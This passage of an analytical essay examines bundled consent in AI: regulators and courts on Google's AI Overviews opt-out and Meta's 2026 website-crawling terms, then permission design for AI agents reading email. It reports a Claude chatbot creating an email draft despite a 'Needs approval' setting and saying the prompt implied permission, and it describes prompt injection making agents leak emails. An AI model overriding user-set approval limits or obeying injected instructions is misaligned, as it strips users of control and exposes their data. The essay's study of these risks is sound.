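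On 9 December 2025, the European Commission opened a formal investigation into whether Google is breaking the EU's ban on abusing a dominant position. It is examining whether Google imposes unfair terms by using publishers' content without appropriate compensation and without letting them refuse unless they give up Google Search. As in the German case against Facebook, the Commission is treating the terms themselves as a possible abuse. The European Publishers Council filed its own complaint in February 2026, and the Commission followed up with a questionnaire that year. Google's worldwide switch partly addresses the complaint about refusal, but not payment or what happened before August 2026.

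In the United States, the News/Media Alliance, a publishers' trade body, asked for an opt-out in the government's case over Google's search monopoly. The court declined to order one in September 2025. The case was about the deals that made Google the default search engine on phones and browsers, so an opt-out for publishers was an awkward remedy. Britain's CMA doesn't have this difficulty because it can write a rule for a problem without first proving that a violation caused it.

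Turkey's competition authority issued an interim order, a temporary measure that applies while a case continues, on 8 October 2026.

### Whether an opt-out gives publishers a choice

In *Opt-out remedies will not fix AI overviews* (2026), the legal scholars Spencer Cohen and Todd Davies argue that regulators have picked the wrong remedy. They separate Google's power over publishers, who supply the content, from its power over where searchers go. The CMA and the Commission have concentrated on publishers, but Cohen and Davies think AI Overviews harm competition by keeping readers on Google, which an opt-out does nothing to stop. Davies discloses that he worked at Google as a software engineer until 2022.

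Refusing AI use of its pages might be pointless for a publisher. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people a day search for how to descale a kettle, and ten equally good sites explain it. Without an AI answer, 600 of them visit one of the sites. With an AI answer, 100 click a link inside it and another 100 click an ordinary result below it.

| | Visits to a site that stays in | Visits to a site that refuses |
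|---|---|---|
| No AI answer exists | 60 | 60 |
| All ten sites stay in | 20 | – |
| One site refuses | 21 | 10 |
| Nine sites refuse | 110 | 10 |
| All ten refuse | – | 60 |

The table assumes that Google shows no AI answer if all ten sites refuse. Each site gets more visits by staying in, whatever the others do. If the other nine stay in, refusing cuts its visits from 20 to 10, and if the other nine refuse, staying in raises its visits from 60 to 110. So all ten stay in and get 20 visits each, although they would each get 60 if they all refused. In practice, even a joint refusal might fail, because Google could ground the answer on a kettle maker's manual.

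A publisher that stays in under these conditions shows only that it prefers 20 visits to 10, not that it welcomes AI Overviews. Similarly, a user who agreed to compulsory training showed only that she preferred using the chatbot to going without it.

Despite this argument, the opt-out has some use. It weakened the tie, because a site that refused AI use of its pages used to lose its ordinary search visits too. It can also help a publisher with unique material, since Google can't easily replace it. Cohen and Davies go too far in saying that the remedy has no coherent justification, but they are right that ending the tie doesn't bring the readers back. Their response to the CMA suggested compulsory licensing. They argued that European publishers already had a right in copyright law to refuse or charge a fee, and that Google's bargaining power had undermined it.

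### What publishers have done so far

Early reports fit their prediction. *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google's AI opt-out* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) quotes Chris Dicker, whose company owns the site Trusted Reviews, saying in the autumn that "everyone is holding off". The Economist's head of generative AI hadn't tested the opt-out either. But publishers had other reasons to wait. Google hadn't yet told them how many clicks its AI features produced, and some were reluctant to experiment just before Black Friday.

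In *We Opted Out of Google AI Search*, Shepard (2026) opted his own search marketing site out of Google's AI features for 28 days. Its links vanished from AI answers within an hour, but it still ranked first in the ordinary results for a search he used as an example. By comparing total clicks with the features on and off, he estimated that they had supplied about 21% of the site's search clicks. Ordinary links also got slightly fewer clicks during the test, which brought the total loss to about 23%.

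On these figures, searchers who no longer saw the site in the AI answer didn't go and find it lower down, as Cohen and Davies would expect. But Google showed the site's links in AI features only 500 to 1,000 times a day. At Shepard's estimated click rate of 0.9%, that is five to nine clicks a day, which ordinary fluctuations could easily hide. He had also worked to get his site cited in AI answers, and he warns against applying the result elsewhere.

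Google began releasing click data worldwide on 1 December, two days before the British deadline. Schwartz (2026) reports in *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data* that Google said half of the sites whose links appear in its AI features every day had a higher click-through rate (clicks divided by impressions) in those features than in its search results as a whole.

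Independent checks have been less favorable to Google's AI features. Southern (2026), in *Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR*, found that across ten sites the combined click-through rate from AI Overviews and AI Mode was under half that of web search. Wilson-Beales (2026), in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here’s what I found*, reported that AI features usually brought a minority of a site's search clicks and had a lower click-through rate than the site's average, though the sample was admittedly unrepresentative. AI impressions had risen on every site in the sample, while click-through rates had fallen on most.

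A publisher can use these figures to estimate roughly how many clicks she puts at risk by refusing. They don't measure how many readers she has already lost to AI answers, which is the number Cohen and Davies care about. Wilson-Beales points out that they also don't show how many of the clicks at risk would come back through ordinary links.

### How the tie could return

The rule against penalties covers ordinary search results, and Google decides where those end. Southern (2026) reported in July, in *AI Opt-Out May Cost Sites A Google Top Stories Spot*, that Google was putting Top Stories, its row of news headlines, inside some AI Overviews. A newspaper that refuses AI use may then lose a headline position it had long before AI answers existed, although Google hasn't confirmed this. Google could cause this loss without lowering anyone's ranking, by moving features publishers value into the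 part of the page that the switch controls.

The CMA has some room to respond. It said in June that its requirement would apply to the AI changes Google announced for search in May, and that it would watch their effects on businesses. It may also be able to use its power to stop Google from incentivising the use of Google's AI features alongside search. But it would probably have to amend the requirement before it could protect a headline inside an AI Overview.

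Tobitt (2026), in *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out*, says Google has reportedly threatened to exclude publishers who refuse AI Overviews from its pilot AI deals. If the deals pay for the use of articles in AI answers, which publishers have been asking for, it is reasonable to pay only those who allow that use. The exclusion would be harder to defend if the deals paid for something else, because publishers would then lose an unrelated contract by refusing AI Overviews.

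Google will have to report to the CMA every six months for the first year on how many publishers use each control. Those reports will be better evidence than a handful of interviews, particularly once page-level controls arrive in March 2027. If publishers who have click data and can choose page by page still allow AI use of nearly all their pages, a lack of information will no longer explain their choice.

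## Meta's 2026 business terms

In October 2026, Meta proposed terms that would have let it crawl the websites of businesses that use Facebook, Instagram, Messenger or WhatsApp. To use Meta's business tools, a business would have had to let Meta collect content from a website that Meta doesn't run. Google, by contrast, wanted AI rights over pages that it already fetched for search.

Suppose a potter sells mugs through her own website and shows them on a free Instagram business account. She has a few thousand followers and has never bought an ad.

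### What the potter would have agreed to

On 15 October, Nieman Lab, a Harvard publication about journalism, revealed the new commercial terms, which were due to start on 30 October. *Meta's New Business Terms Appear to Supersede Opt-Outs for A.I. Training* (Heer, 2026) quotes Nieman Lab's finding that the terms covered business accounts that manage pages and groups, run ads, send marketing messages or use Meta's business dashboard. A company was covered even if it had never bought an ad (Kubicki, 2026, *Meta Commercial Terms allow AI crawling from Oct 30*), so the terms would have applied to the potter.

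Bot Mutiny's *Meta Removes AI Scraping Language From Commercial Terms* (2026) reproduces the main clause, under which businesses would authorise Meta, or anyone acting for it, to use scrapers and bots to "access, index, cache, analyze, collect, retrieve, or crawl" any web pages "associated with your products or services". Meta could return periodically for updates. It could also create "test credentials", which, according to the News/Media Alliance's *An Open Letter to Mark Zuckerberg* (2026), means accounts that would get Meta past a site's registration wall. Another sentence let Meta use what it found to "provide, develop, improve, research, train, and maintain the integrity of" its products.

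According to the News/Media Alliance, continued use counted as acceptance, and a business that objected had to "stop all access or use of our Products for business or commercial purposes". By posting a photo of a new mug on 31 October, the potter would have given Meta permission to copy her whole site, even if she had never clicked to agree. To refuse, she would have had to give up her Instagram business account and the followers who find her there.

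### How Meta came to shelve the terms

According to Tameez (2026), in *Meta pulls down controversial terms of service*, Meta removed the word "train" on 16 October, the day after the report, and limited the use of the content to "advertising and business products". On 23 October it postponed the start date to 20 November. Meta's British preview page still gave the old date that evening, according to Rijo (2026), in *Meta delays website-crawling terms to Nov 20 after publisher complaints*, even though people's next post would count as agreement.

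By then publishers were going to regulators and courts. The European Commission received a formal competition complaint on 22 October. In Norway, ten media companies sued with the backing of MBL, the Norwegian Media Businesses' Association. Digital Journal's *Norway media take legal action to block Meta from using content* (2026) reported that MBL's chair said Meta was using publishers' investments to develop AI services that compete directly with the publishers.

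The Oslo District Court ruled on 28 October, the same week that the industry took legal action, according to MBL's *Norwegian Media Companies Prevail in Court Against Meta* (2026). The court's interim order stops Meta from applying the new terms until a final decision on whether they are lawful, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Leaves Commercial Terms Rollout Date Open as Norwegian Court Pauses Changes* (2026). The Free Speech Center's *Meta delays new business terms after outcry over potential web scraping* (2026), which carries an Associated Press report, puts the number of companies behind the request at 180, perhaps because it counts the supporters or subsidiaries of the ten. It also quotes MBL's chair as saying the court agreed that Meta was dominant and the terms unreasonable. That is the winning side's summary of a quick ruling, so a full hearing could still reach the opposite conclusion.

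Also on 28 October, Meta's communications chief, Andy Stone, promised not to change the policy without consulting industry groups, even if that took the company past 20 November. Two days later, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened an investigation into whether Meta is abusing a dominant position. The CMA (2026) was concerned that businesses would have no choice about whether or how Meta used their content. Meta replied that there were "no grounds" for an investigation because it had already committed to consulting publishers (Stanciuc, 2026, *CMA opens Meta investigation over use of publishers’ content for AI*).

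São Paulo judge Guilherme Madeira Dezem went furthest. On 3 November, in a case brought by three Brazilian press associations, he ordered Meta to stop collecting their members' content to train AI and suspended the clause. He thought the harm would be irreversible once training had happened, and he called the demand a "toll for remaining connected" to the channels where people get their news (translated in The Straits Times' *Court orders Meta to halt training on Brazilian media content*, 2026). Gama (2026), reporting on behalf of one of the associations in *Justiça proíbe Meta de usar conteúdo jornalístico sem autorização*, says Meta must also keep the members' accounts, pages and tools fully working if they refuse the terms. Meta faces a fine of a million reais for each day it disobeys, up to 100 million. The judge ruled without hearing from Meta, so this order is provisional too.

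On 5 November Meta took down the preview of the terms. It wrote in a notice that the updates "are now paused" and that the existing terms remain in effect (Cole, 2026, *Everyone Everywhere Hated Meta’s New AI Training Terms. Now, They’re On Pause*). Meta gave no new date.

### What Meta said the clause was for

Stone wrote on 16 October that Meta wanted accurate information about products for sale on other websites, to use in ads and recommendations, and that the update was "not about scraping news sites". Meta also said it wasn't changing how it uses crawlers. The purpose Stone gave is believable. If the potter advertised a mug at €20 and later raised the price on her site to €25, Meta would have to fetch the page again to keep the ad accurate.

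Three legal experts who read the terms for Nieman Lab thought that Meta could use the wording to argue that it may scrape news sites and train AI products on them. Stone's description of Meta's plans doesn't contradict this reading of the contract, and Meta could change its plans without changing the contract. A company that only wants prices and stock levels could limit the clause to product pages, but this one covered every page on the site.

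Meta's best answer was that site owners could still use robots.txt to tell its crawlers to stay out. If Meta respected that instruction, consent to training would hardly be tied to the service, because a business could refuse training and keep its account. But under the terms, objectors were to stop using the products. According to Heer (2026), in *Meta Revises Its Commercial Terms of Service Again*, legal experts still thought after the October revision that the contract might override robots.txt. Meta could have settled the matter by adding one sentence to the terms promising to respect publishers' reservations against scraping, which was the first of MBL's three demands.

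The head of the Association of American Publishers argued that by asking for permission, Meta had implicitly admitted that it needed it. That doesn't quite follow, because a careful company may ask for permission it thinks it doesn't need. American courts have disagreed about whether training on copyrighted work is "fair use", which needs no permission, and Heer suggests that the clause would have protected Meta if its fair use defense failed.

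### What the missing word changed

Removing "train" mattered. The original text covered all of Meta's products, which the News/Media Alliance took to include its chatbot, Meta AI. On a natural reading, the revised text didn't let Meta use the potter's site to improve a general chatbot. The Alliance's view that the revision "changes little" understates this change but is mostly right about the rest.

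The revised terms still let Meta "develop, improve, research, and maintain" advertising and business products, which they didn't define. They also incorporated by reference Meta's Business Agents, which are AI tools for businesses. Improving an AI tool often involves training it, so omitting the word doesn't clearly rule out training. A promise not to train on the content would have been clearer.

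After the removal, Meta could still have crawled and stored whole sites. It could later have widened the permitted uses the same way it introduced these terms, by giving notice and treating continued use as acceptance. The revision also offered no payment or separate way to refuse.

| | Terms in force | Draft of 15 October | Revision of 16 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose websites Meta may crawl | Advertisers' | Any business user's | Any business user's |
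| Permitted uses | Include training | All Meta products, including training | Advertising and business products |
| How to refuse | Don't buy ads | Give up all business use | Give up all business use |

### What refusing would have cost

Meta's position closely matches that of Nozick's drug supplier. The potter has had her Instagram account under commercial terms from March 2024, which contained no crawling clause. She would have lost the account unless she gave Meta a new right over something else she owns. Measured against what normally happens, that is a threat.

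On Wertheimer's view, whether the potter's agreement would have been free depends on what Meta owes her, which may be very little for a free account. But if Meta is dominant and competition law bars dominant companies from imposing unfair terms, she is entitled to fair ones, and losing her account for refusing unfair ones leaves her worse off than she ought to be. The Oslo court's interim finding on dominance is therefore also relevant to whether she would have agreed freely.

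She could advertise elsewhere, but she can't take her followers with her. Frankfurt's condition, that the person needs the thing to avoid a serious decline in welfare, probably holds for a sole trader who gets most of her orders through Instagram. A national newspaper with many subscribers would dislike leaving but could survive it. Yet the publishers got the court orders. The Brazilian order protects only members of three press associations, but MBL pointed out that the terms could reach any Norwegian business with a Facebook or Instagram page.

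The unfairness is easier to judge for publishers than it was for chatbot users, because AI companies already pay some publishers for licences. Slashdot's *Meta May Use Sweeping New Commercial TOS to Avoid Millions* (2026) reports legal experts' warning that the terms could undermine those deals. Publishers already had free access to Meta's huge audience without the clause, so even if Meta cited that access as compensation, they would have received nothing extra for the extra right.

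### Whether a business page needs the crawling

An Instagram account works without Meta ever visiting the owner's website, as the potter's has for years. But if she pays Meta to advertise a mug, Meta has good reason to fetch the page the ad links to, and she would probably expect it. Fetching a page for this purpose is close to grounding.

Recommending products that nobody has paid to advertise is less clear-cut. Some sellers would be delighted if Meta picked up their new stock automatically and others wouldn't care, which is a good reason to offer crawling as an option in the account settings. Researching and developing new products is plainly separable, since the potter would notice no difference if Meta left her site out.

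A narrower clause could therefore have served the purpose Stone described by allowing Meta to display and check only the pages that a business advertises or lists in a product catalogue. MBL's second demand was that any use of journalism in AI products should depend on a separate, voluntary and paid agreement. Its third was that Meta shouldn't marginalise publishers who decline to sign, which resembles the rule against penalties that the CMA imposed on Google.

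### Permissions that weren't the business's to give

The clause also covered pages "made available through your or users' use" of Meta's products. Read literally, it means the potter authorises Meta to crawl a magazine if she links to its review of her mugs. She can't give that permission, just as the woman in Lyon couldn't give it for her brother's email. The News/Media Alliance raised a similar objection about content that readers post on publishers' sites.

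A business may not have full rights to the content on its own pages. A newspaper may have bought the right to print a freelancer's photo but not the right to license it for AI. And a junior employee often runs the newspaper's Instagram account, and she would have accepted the terms for the whole company by posting there.

Agreeing to terms by continued use can also conflict with a business's refusal of AI training elsewhere. If a Czech shop's website refuses AI training through Shoptet's preset, its owner would still have agreed to Meta's AI training by continuing to post on the shop's Facebook page. She might never have thought about either choice.

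European data protection law offers little help here, since the rule against making a service conditional on consent covers only personal data. Cole cites the European Commission's guidance that the GDPR doesn't govern data about companies, unless the data allows someone to identify a person. The potter might be able to object to Meta's use of her biography, but not to its use of her glaze descriptions. The Brazilian judge relied instead on signs of copyright infringement and contractual abuse, and the Norwegian and British cases depend on market dominance.

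### The terms still in force

Pausing the update changed little for advertisers, because Meta's existing ad terms already let it crawl their websites, including for training (Southern, 2026, *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20*). Meta's claim that its edits didn't broaden its existing rights therefore holds up reasonably well for businesses that buy ads. It doesn't hold up for the potter, because the new terms would have extended that right from ad buyers to every business user (Southern, 2026, *Meta's New Terms Expand Crawling Rights Beyond Advertisers*).

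The British investigation may cover those older rights, because it includes Meta's existing commercial terms as well as the revisions, according to the CMA's *Suspected abuse of a dominant position in relation to Meta’s commercial terms* (2026). The CMA expects to gather information until January 2027. It can't write a rule for Meta as it did for Google, because it hasn't designated Meta as having strategic market status. Instead, it has to show that Meta is dominant and that the terms abuse that dominance, although it can order interim measures to prevent significant damage. Its board will consider the next candidates for designation in spring 2027.

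## Permissions for AI agents

Most of the pages Meta wanted to crawl were open to anyone, but an AI agent, a program that uses a model to carry out tasks in other software, often needs things only its user can see, such as her mailbox. Bundled consent to an agent's permissions is harder to judge than a training clause, because the agent can't do much without some of that access.

Suppose the woman in Lyon gets an email from her dentist saying she is due for a check-up and should reply with a time. She asks ChatGPT to deal with it.

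### How an agent gets into a mailbox

A user first has to connect her Gmail account to the app. Google shows her a screen that names the app and lists the permissions it requests. Each item is a scope, a named bundle of rights such as "Send email on your behalf". If she accepts, Google gives the app a token, a long string of characters that the app sends with each request instead of her password. Apps can usually renew their tokens, so accepting once gives the app access until she disconnects the account.

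This system, called OAuth, is much better than giving an app her password. But Google checks only whether a scope covers the request, and can't tell whether the request has anything to do with the dentist. The table compares what the task needs with typical scopes for Gmail and Google Calendar.

| What the agent needs to do | Typical scope | What else the scope allows |
|---|---|---|
| Read the dentist's email | View email messages and settings | Reading every other message in the mailbox |
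| Find a free hour | View events on all calendars | Reading what she is doing at all other times |
| Reply to the dentist | Send email on her behalf | Writing to anyone, about anything |
| Add the appointment | View and edit events on all calendars | Changing any other event |

Google offers some narrower scopes. One lets an add-on see messages only while the user is running it, so she could open the dentist's email and call up the agent there. But that scope wouldn't work for an agent that watches her inbox while she is at work. Some requests are also broad because of how Google groups the rights. Cronofy, a scheduling service, has to ask for the power to delete calendars permanently, because Google puts it in the same scope as other operations Cronofy needs. Cronofy says it has no code that could delete a calendar.

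*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that dividing the scopes more finely wouldn't solve the problem. A scope covers a kind of action, such as transferring money, while a task calls for a particular action, such as transferring $100 to Bob. Nobody could write a list of scopes that covers every particular action an agent might need to take, such as offering a certain dentist Tuesday at ten.

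Excess permissions are dangerous even if the provider is honest. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in an email or web page, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* warns that such instructions could make an agent send a user's emails to an outside service without her knowledge. An agent that could read only the dentist's email and write only to the dentist could leak very little.

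### Acting, keeping and training

Connecting a mailbox to an AI agent can involve three permissions. The agent needs permission to act, which here means reading and replying to email. The provider may also want permission to keep what the agent reads and to train on it. Google's permission screen mainly covers the agent's permission to act. Booking a dentist appointment requires keeping emails for a day or two if the dentist is slow to answer, but it doesn't require training on them.

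OpenAI's terms for connected Google accounts treat the three differently. If Memory is on, ChatGPT may use relevant information from her email to personalise later answers. Disconnecting Gmail doesn't delete existing chats or memories, so she has to find and delete those herself. According to OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT*, when ChatGPT uses a connected app, it may also send that app relevant parts of the conversation and, where permitted, relevant memories. The app's provider then handles them under its own terms.

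OpenAI promises not to train its general models on data taken directly from connected Google apps, even if "Improve the model for everyone" is on. Besides the usual exception for feedback, there are exceptions for text the user copies in and anything ChatGPT includes in its reply. The last exception is large because part of an agent's job is to report back. If ChatGPT writes "Your dentist wants to look at the crown again, so I offered Tuesday", it has moved part of an email into a conversation that OpenAI may train on. If the user turns the setting off, OpenAI says it won't use app data to improve its models, even if the data appears in a chat.

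Google's policy for outside developers is stricter than most privacy terms in this field. It forbids them to use a user's Workspace data to train any model except one personalised for that user, and the user can't waive this restriction. Developers must also explain their data use on a separate screen from unrelated disclosures, and may not treat leaving that screen as consent. The training ban has no stated exception for email text that appears in a reply, so it isn't obvious how OpenAI's exception fits with it.

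That policy governs other companies' access to Google's users. For its own products, Google (2026) says that it doesn't train its foundational models on personal emails, and that Gemini inside Gmail keeps nothing once it has finished a request. Someone who still wants to keep Gemini out of her inbox has to untick "Smart features". PC Gamer's *Google isn't scanning your Gmail to train Gemini* points out that this also removes automatic email categories.

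Agents that work through a browser mostly bypass scopes, because they can act on sites the user has already signed in to. Gemini's "auto browse" in Chrome works across the user's open tabs, and a single setting turns it on or off. Google calls the feature experimental and tells users that they are responsible for what it does. Google's Gemini privacy notice lists data that includes screen captures and cookies holding website login information. Google says it uses Gemini data to improve its services, among other purposes.

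OpenAI's browser, Atlas, was more careful about training. According to *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas*, OpenAI didn't train on the pages people visited unless they opted in, but permission to train on someone's ordinary chats also covered their chats in Atlas. OpenAI has since retired Atlas and moved its browser agents into ChatGPT.

The permission controls on these agents are uneven. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in May and June. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked for approval of every action that a permission covered. In agent mode, where ChatGPT controls a remote browser, they found no permission settings, and ChatGPT opened Gmail freely. Limits that a user had set in chat mode would not have applied in agent mode.

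### What happened on phones

Android, Google's phone system, had an earlier version of this problem. It used to bundle an app's permissions into one list, shown just before installation, and users had to accept the whole list or go without the app.

Few people read the list of permissions an app requests. *Android Permissions* (2012), by Adrienne Porter Felt, Elizabeth Ha and colleagues, combined an internet survey of 308 Android users with a laboratory study of 25. In both, 17% paid attention to the permissions during a given installation, and 42% of the laboratory participants didn't know that permissions existed. Only 3% of the survey respondents answered three comprehension questions correctly. *Bayesian Evaluation of User App Choices in the Presence of Risk Communication* (2020) reports that another team found in 2016 that 13% of participants clicked to view the permissions.

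The list did affect some users' decisions. A majority of Felt and colleagues' survey respondents said they had rejected an app over its permissions at least once, and a fifth of the laboratory participants could give concrete details. So a minority of users took the requests seriously, but they couldn't refuse one permission without losing the app.

Users weren't entirely to blame for their inattention. *Making Smartphone Application Permissions Meaningful for the Average User* (2019) describes Android's permissions as both too fine-grained and too coarse-grained. Some concerned technical details that hardly anyone could interpret, while others gave an app far more access than it needed. Gmail's scopes are easier to understand, but they are still too coarse-grained.

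From version 6.0, Android let people decide on permissions one at a time, and newer versions ask when the app first wants the data, as *The Design of the User Interfaces for Privacy Enhancements for Android* (2021) describes. A person can now refuse to share her location with a game and lose only the feature that uses it, unless the developer makes the permission a condition of using the app. The timing also helps, because the reason a map app needs her location is fairly clear when she is looking for a street, though this doesn't guarantee that she understands the request.

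Asking for permissions at the start or one at a time works on phones because a typical app needs only a few. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) argues that neither method suits AI agents. An agent works out what it needs during a task, so nobody can list its permissions in advance, and it may need so many pieces of data that asking about each would defeat the purpose of having an agent.

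### Broad requests or constant ones

A provider that asks for broad permission once makes the user choose between giving the agent access to her whole mailbox and not using the agent. Asking her to approve every step gives her many real choices, but she soon starts approving requests without considering them, which engineers call approval fatigue.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's tool for programmers, approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the prompts are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone proves little. Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks and swapped one prompt in each session for a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers caught it. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

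Anthropic was arguing for replacing these prompts. People working in a test environment also have less to protect than people working on their own projects, and they may get bored sooner. Even so, a safeguard that catches one dangerous command in seven gives little protection, and it would have to be several times better in real use to change that judgement.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested 113 Americans who worked outside the software industry, since most people who use an email agent aren't programmers. Each supervised a simulated assistant through the same day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading the user's bank transactions or posting publicly that she was travelling. One group approved or refused every action. For the second, a model let routine actions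 through and passed the rest to the user. The third began by setting a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| | User approves each action | Model screens first | User sets standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |

Standing rules did worst, although they had seemed the obvious way out of the dilemma. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. Perhaps having set the rules made them feel safer. Participants in all three groups reported high control.

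The exact numbers warrant caution because no real money or mail was at stake, Yan added some participants to the third group after random assignment had ended, and that group's gap with the second wasn't statistically reliable after correction for multiple tests. Participants may well have welcomed some actions they hadn't requested, such as calling the airport to confirm the flight, which everyone in the third group who saw the prompt approved. Access to private messages is more worrying. When participants in the first group saw a request to read them, 35% agreed, though no task called for it.

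Wu and colleagues found the same willingness to share when they asked 205 people to decide what data a future assistant could share with various tools. Of these participants, 97% shared something the task didn't need. When they mistakenly thought data was necessary, they shared it 78% of the time. An agent that requests too much data will therefore usually get it, since most people assume there is a reason for the request.

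### Narrower permissions and their limits

One proposal is to derive an agent's permissions from the task it is given. When the woman types her request, the system would grant access to the dentist's messages, her free hours over the next fortnight, one reply to that address and one new calendar event. Sharma and colleagues designed a system in which submitting a task authorises exactly the operations needed to carry it out faithfully. This limit is meant to hold even if malware or a prompt injection has taken over the agent. To evaluate the system, they built a benchmark of 100 ordinary tasks and 634 adversarial requests.

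*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) found that giving an agent only the permissions its current task requires is feasible, though the approach is not yet ready to deploy. An agent can't misuse a credential it never received, however capable it is. Employers assign permissions by role because nobody could reset a person's access for every task, but an agent's task arrives as text, so software can compute its permissions on the spot.

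I think inferring an agent's permissions from the user's request is the most promising of these ideas, and Dougherty's account of consent helps explain why. If a user asks an agent to book a check-up, her request is good evidence that she permits the steps this requires, but no evidence that she permits a search of her bank statements. She also doesn't have to answer extra permission prompts.

It works less well for vague requests. "Sort out my health stuff" might cover ten years of email, and the software has to guess where to stop. Google's scopes also can't express these limits, so someone has to enforce them between the agent and Gmail. Yan built a small checkpoint of this kind, in which a model sorted tools by their likely consequences. In a simulation, a "never" rule let through 14% of the tools it should have blocked.

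Another approach is to predict the user's answers. Wu and colleagues built a model that learned from each person's earlier decisions and from those of similar people. It matched participants' choices 85% of the time, or 67% when it had no history from the person. But participants often shared too much, so a model that predicted their choices perfectly would also share too much. And when the system allows something because similar people allowed it, the user hasn't given permission, and the system is only guessing that she would.

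The industry has mostly adopted automatic review, where a model checks each action and blocks the risky ones. In Anthropic's experiment, its reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. In late October, Anthropic began making it the default in most of its Claude apps. Automatic review is clearly better than a tired human at preventing disasters. But the reviewer checks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems, which doesn't cover an agent reading her brother's emails while looking for the dentist's.

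Automatic review can also leave people unsure what they have agreed to. Michael and Roesner set a permission in the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", and it still created an email draft without asking. Claude said their prompt had implied permission. That may have been a sensible reading, but someone who picks "Needs approval" expects to be asked. Michael and Roesner found no way to turn the behaviour off except by disabling the tool.

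An easier improvement would be to ask people to approve plans instead of individual steps. Claude Code's users reject only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of plans. Some of those plans were surely rejected because they would work badly, not because they went too far. Still, the difference suggests that people read a request when it describes something they care about. Most people could properly answer a single request such as "I'll read the dentist's email, check your calendar for next week and reply with two times."

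Approval fatigue is a good reason not to ask about every action, but it doesn't justify leaving out a separate question about training, because the answer doesn't change from one task to the next. A user could answer it once, when she connects her mailbox, and could decide then how long the provider keeps what the agent reads. Research on permissions mostly overlooks what the provider does with the data. Of the 21 proposed systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed, only one addressed the risk that the agent's own provider might misuse the data. Even an agent allowed only to read one email and book one appointment could still pass the email on for training.

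### The people on the other end

Google asks only the woman in Lyon for permission, but her calendar also lists friends who never chose to use an assistant. If she connects her mailbox, an agent may read her brother's angry email whenever it searches for something.

People sometimes protect other people's privacy. In Wu and colleagues' study, participants withheld a child's name 65% of the time when the assistant requested it. But a name on a form is easy to notice, and few people would review ten years of correspondence for other people's information before clicking "Allow".

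Asking everyone whose messages an agent might read isn't practical for ordinary tasks. The agent would have to email the dentist for consent before it could read the dentist's email. Consent isn't needed there either, since a dentist who asks for a reply expects someone to read the message, and people have long let secretaries do that. The user's brother has a better complaint if the agent reads his emails, because he wrote to his sister and the task has nothing to do with him. Narrow permissions help him more than any consent screen could, because an agent limited to the dentist's messages never opens his.

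Training is different, since his sister can't agree to it for him. Knodel and colleagues argue that in encrypted messaging, where confidentiality is the point of the service, companies can't train shared models on messages without breaking the promise of encryption. They also argue that any AI feature should use a person's messages only to fulfil that person's own requests. Email providers never promised the same confidentiality, but the second condition would suit a mailbox agent just as well, and the woman in Lyon would lose nothing by it.

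Rules of this kind protect her brother because she can't waive them. Google's ban on training by outside developers has the same effect, though it's a rule for Google's own platform and Google can change it. OpenAI's exception for replies weakens his protection. If she asks ChatGPT what her brother wanted and it summarises his email, OpenAI may train on the conversation, including his words, and only her setting can prevent that.

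## Rules that would separate the request from the service

A ban that nobody can waive also prevents training on data from people who would gladly agree to it. Most other proposals let users decide, and limit how the company may ask them or what it may do if they refuse. Lawmakers, competition authorities and Apple have already tried several of these proposals.

### Asking separately

Anthropic's 2025 pop-up used one button to accept the contract and confirm the training toggle. A rule requiring a separate question would fix that but add one more screen. American medical privacy law has such a rule. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), a hospital may put a clinical trial and some optional research, such as storing tissue for later studies, on the same form, but it must then give the patient a chance to opt in to the optional research.

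Even when the request is separate from the terms, the company writes it, and the wording affects how many people agree. Apple requires other companies' apps to ask whether the user will allow them to "track" her, but uses a different prompt for personalised ads in its own apps. Baviskar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) showed the prompts at random to 11,000 adults in the United States and Britain. Agreement was 12.4 percentage points lower with the prompt Apple requires of other companies than with its own. Some of that gap may be sensible, since following someone across many companies is different from following her within one. But "Improve the model for everyone" would probably also get more agreement than "Let OpenAI train on your chats".

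A regulator could set the wording of the request, as Apple does for its developers. Whoever sets it should not compete with the companies that have to use it.

Companies can also surround a neutral question with persuasion. Before Apple's prompt appears, developers may explain why they want the data. DeGiulio, Lee and Birrell, in *Ask App Not to Track*, examined how the top 200 free iPhone apps framed their requests, including any extra pages before or after the prompt.

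### Keeping the service after a refusal

Since April 2021, iPhone apps have had to ask before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Apple's *User Privacy and Data Use*, a guide for developers, ruled out withholding features from people who refuse or rewarding people who agree. Apple's *App Review Guidelines* also forbid developers to make paid features depend on users granting access to usage data, or to force people to consent to data access the app doesn't need. Apple rejects apps that break these rules. In March 2024 a developer complained on Apple's *App Tracking Transparency* forum that Apple had rejected an app for requiring users to enable tracking before they could reserve a table.

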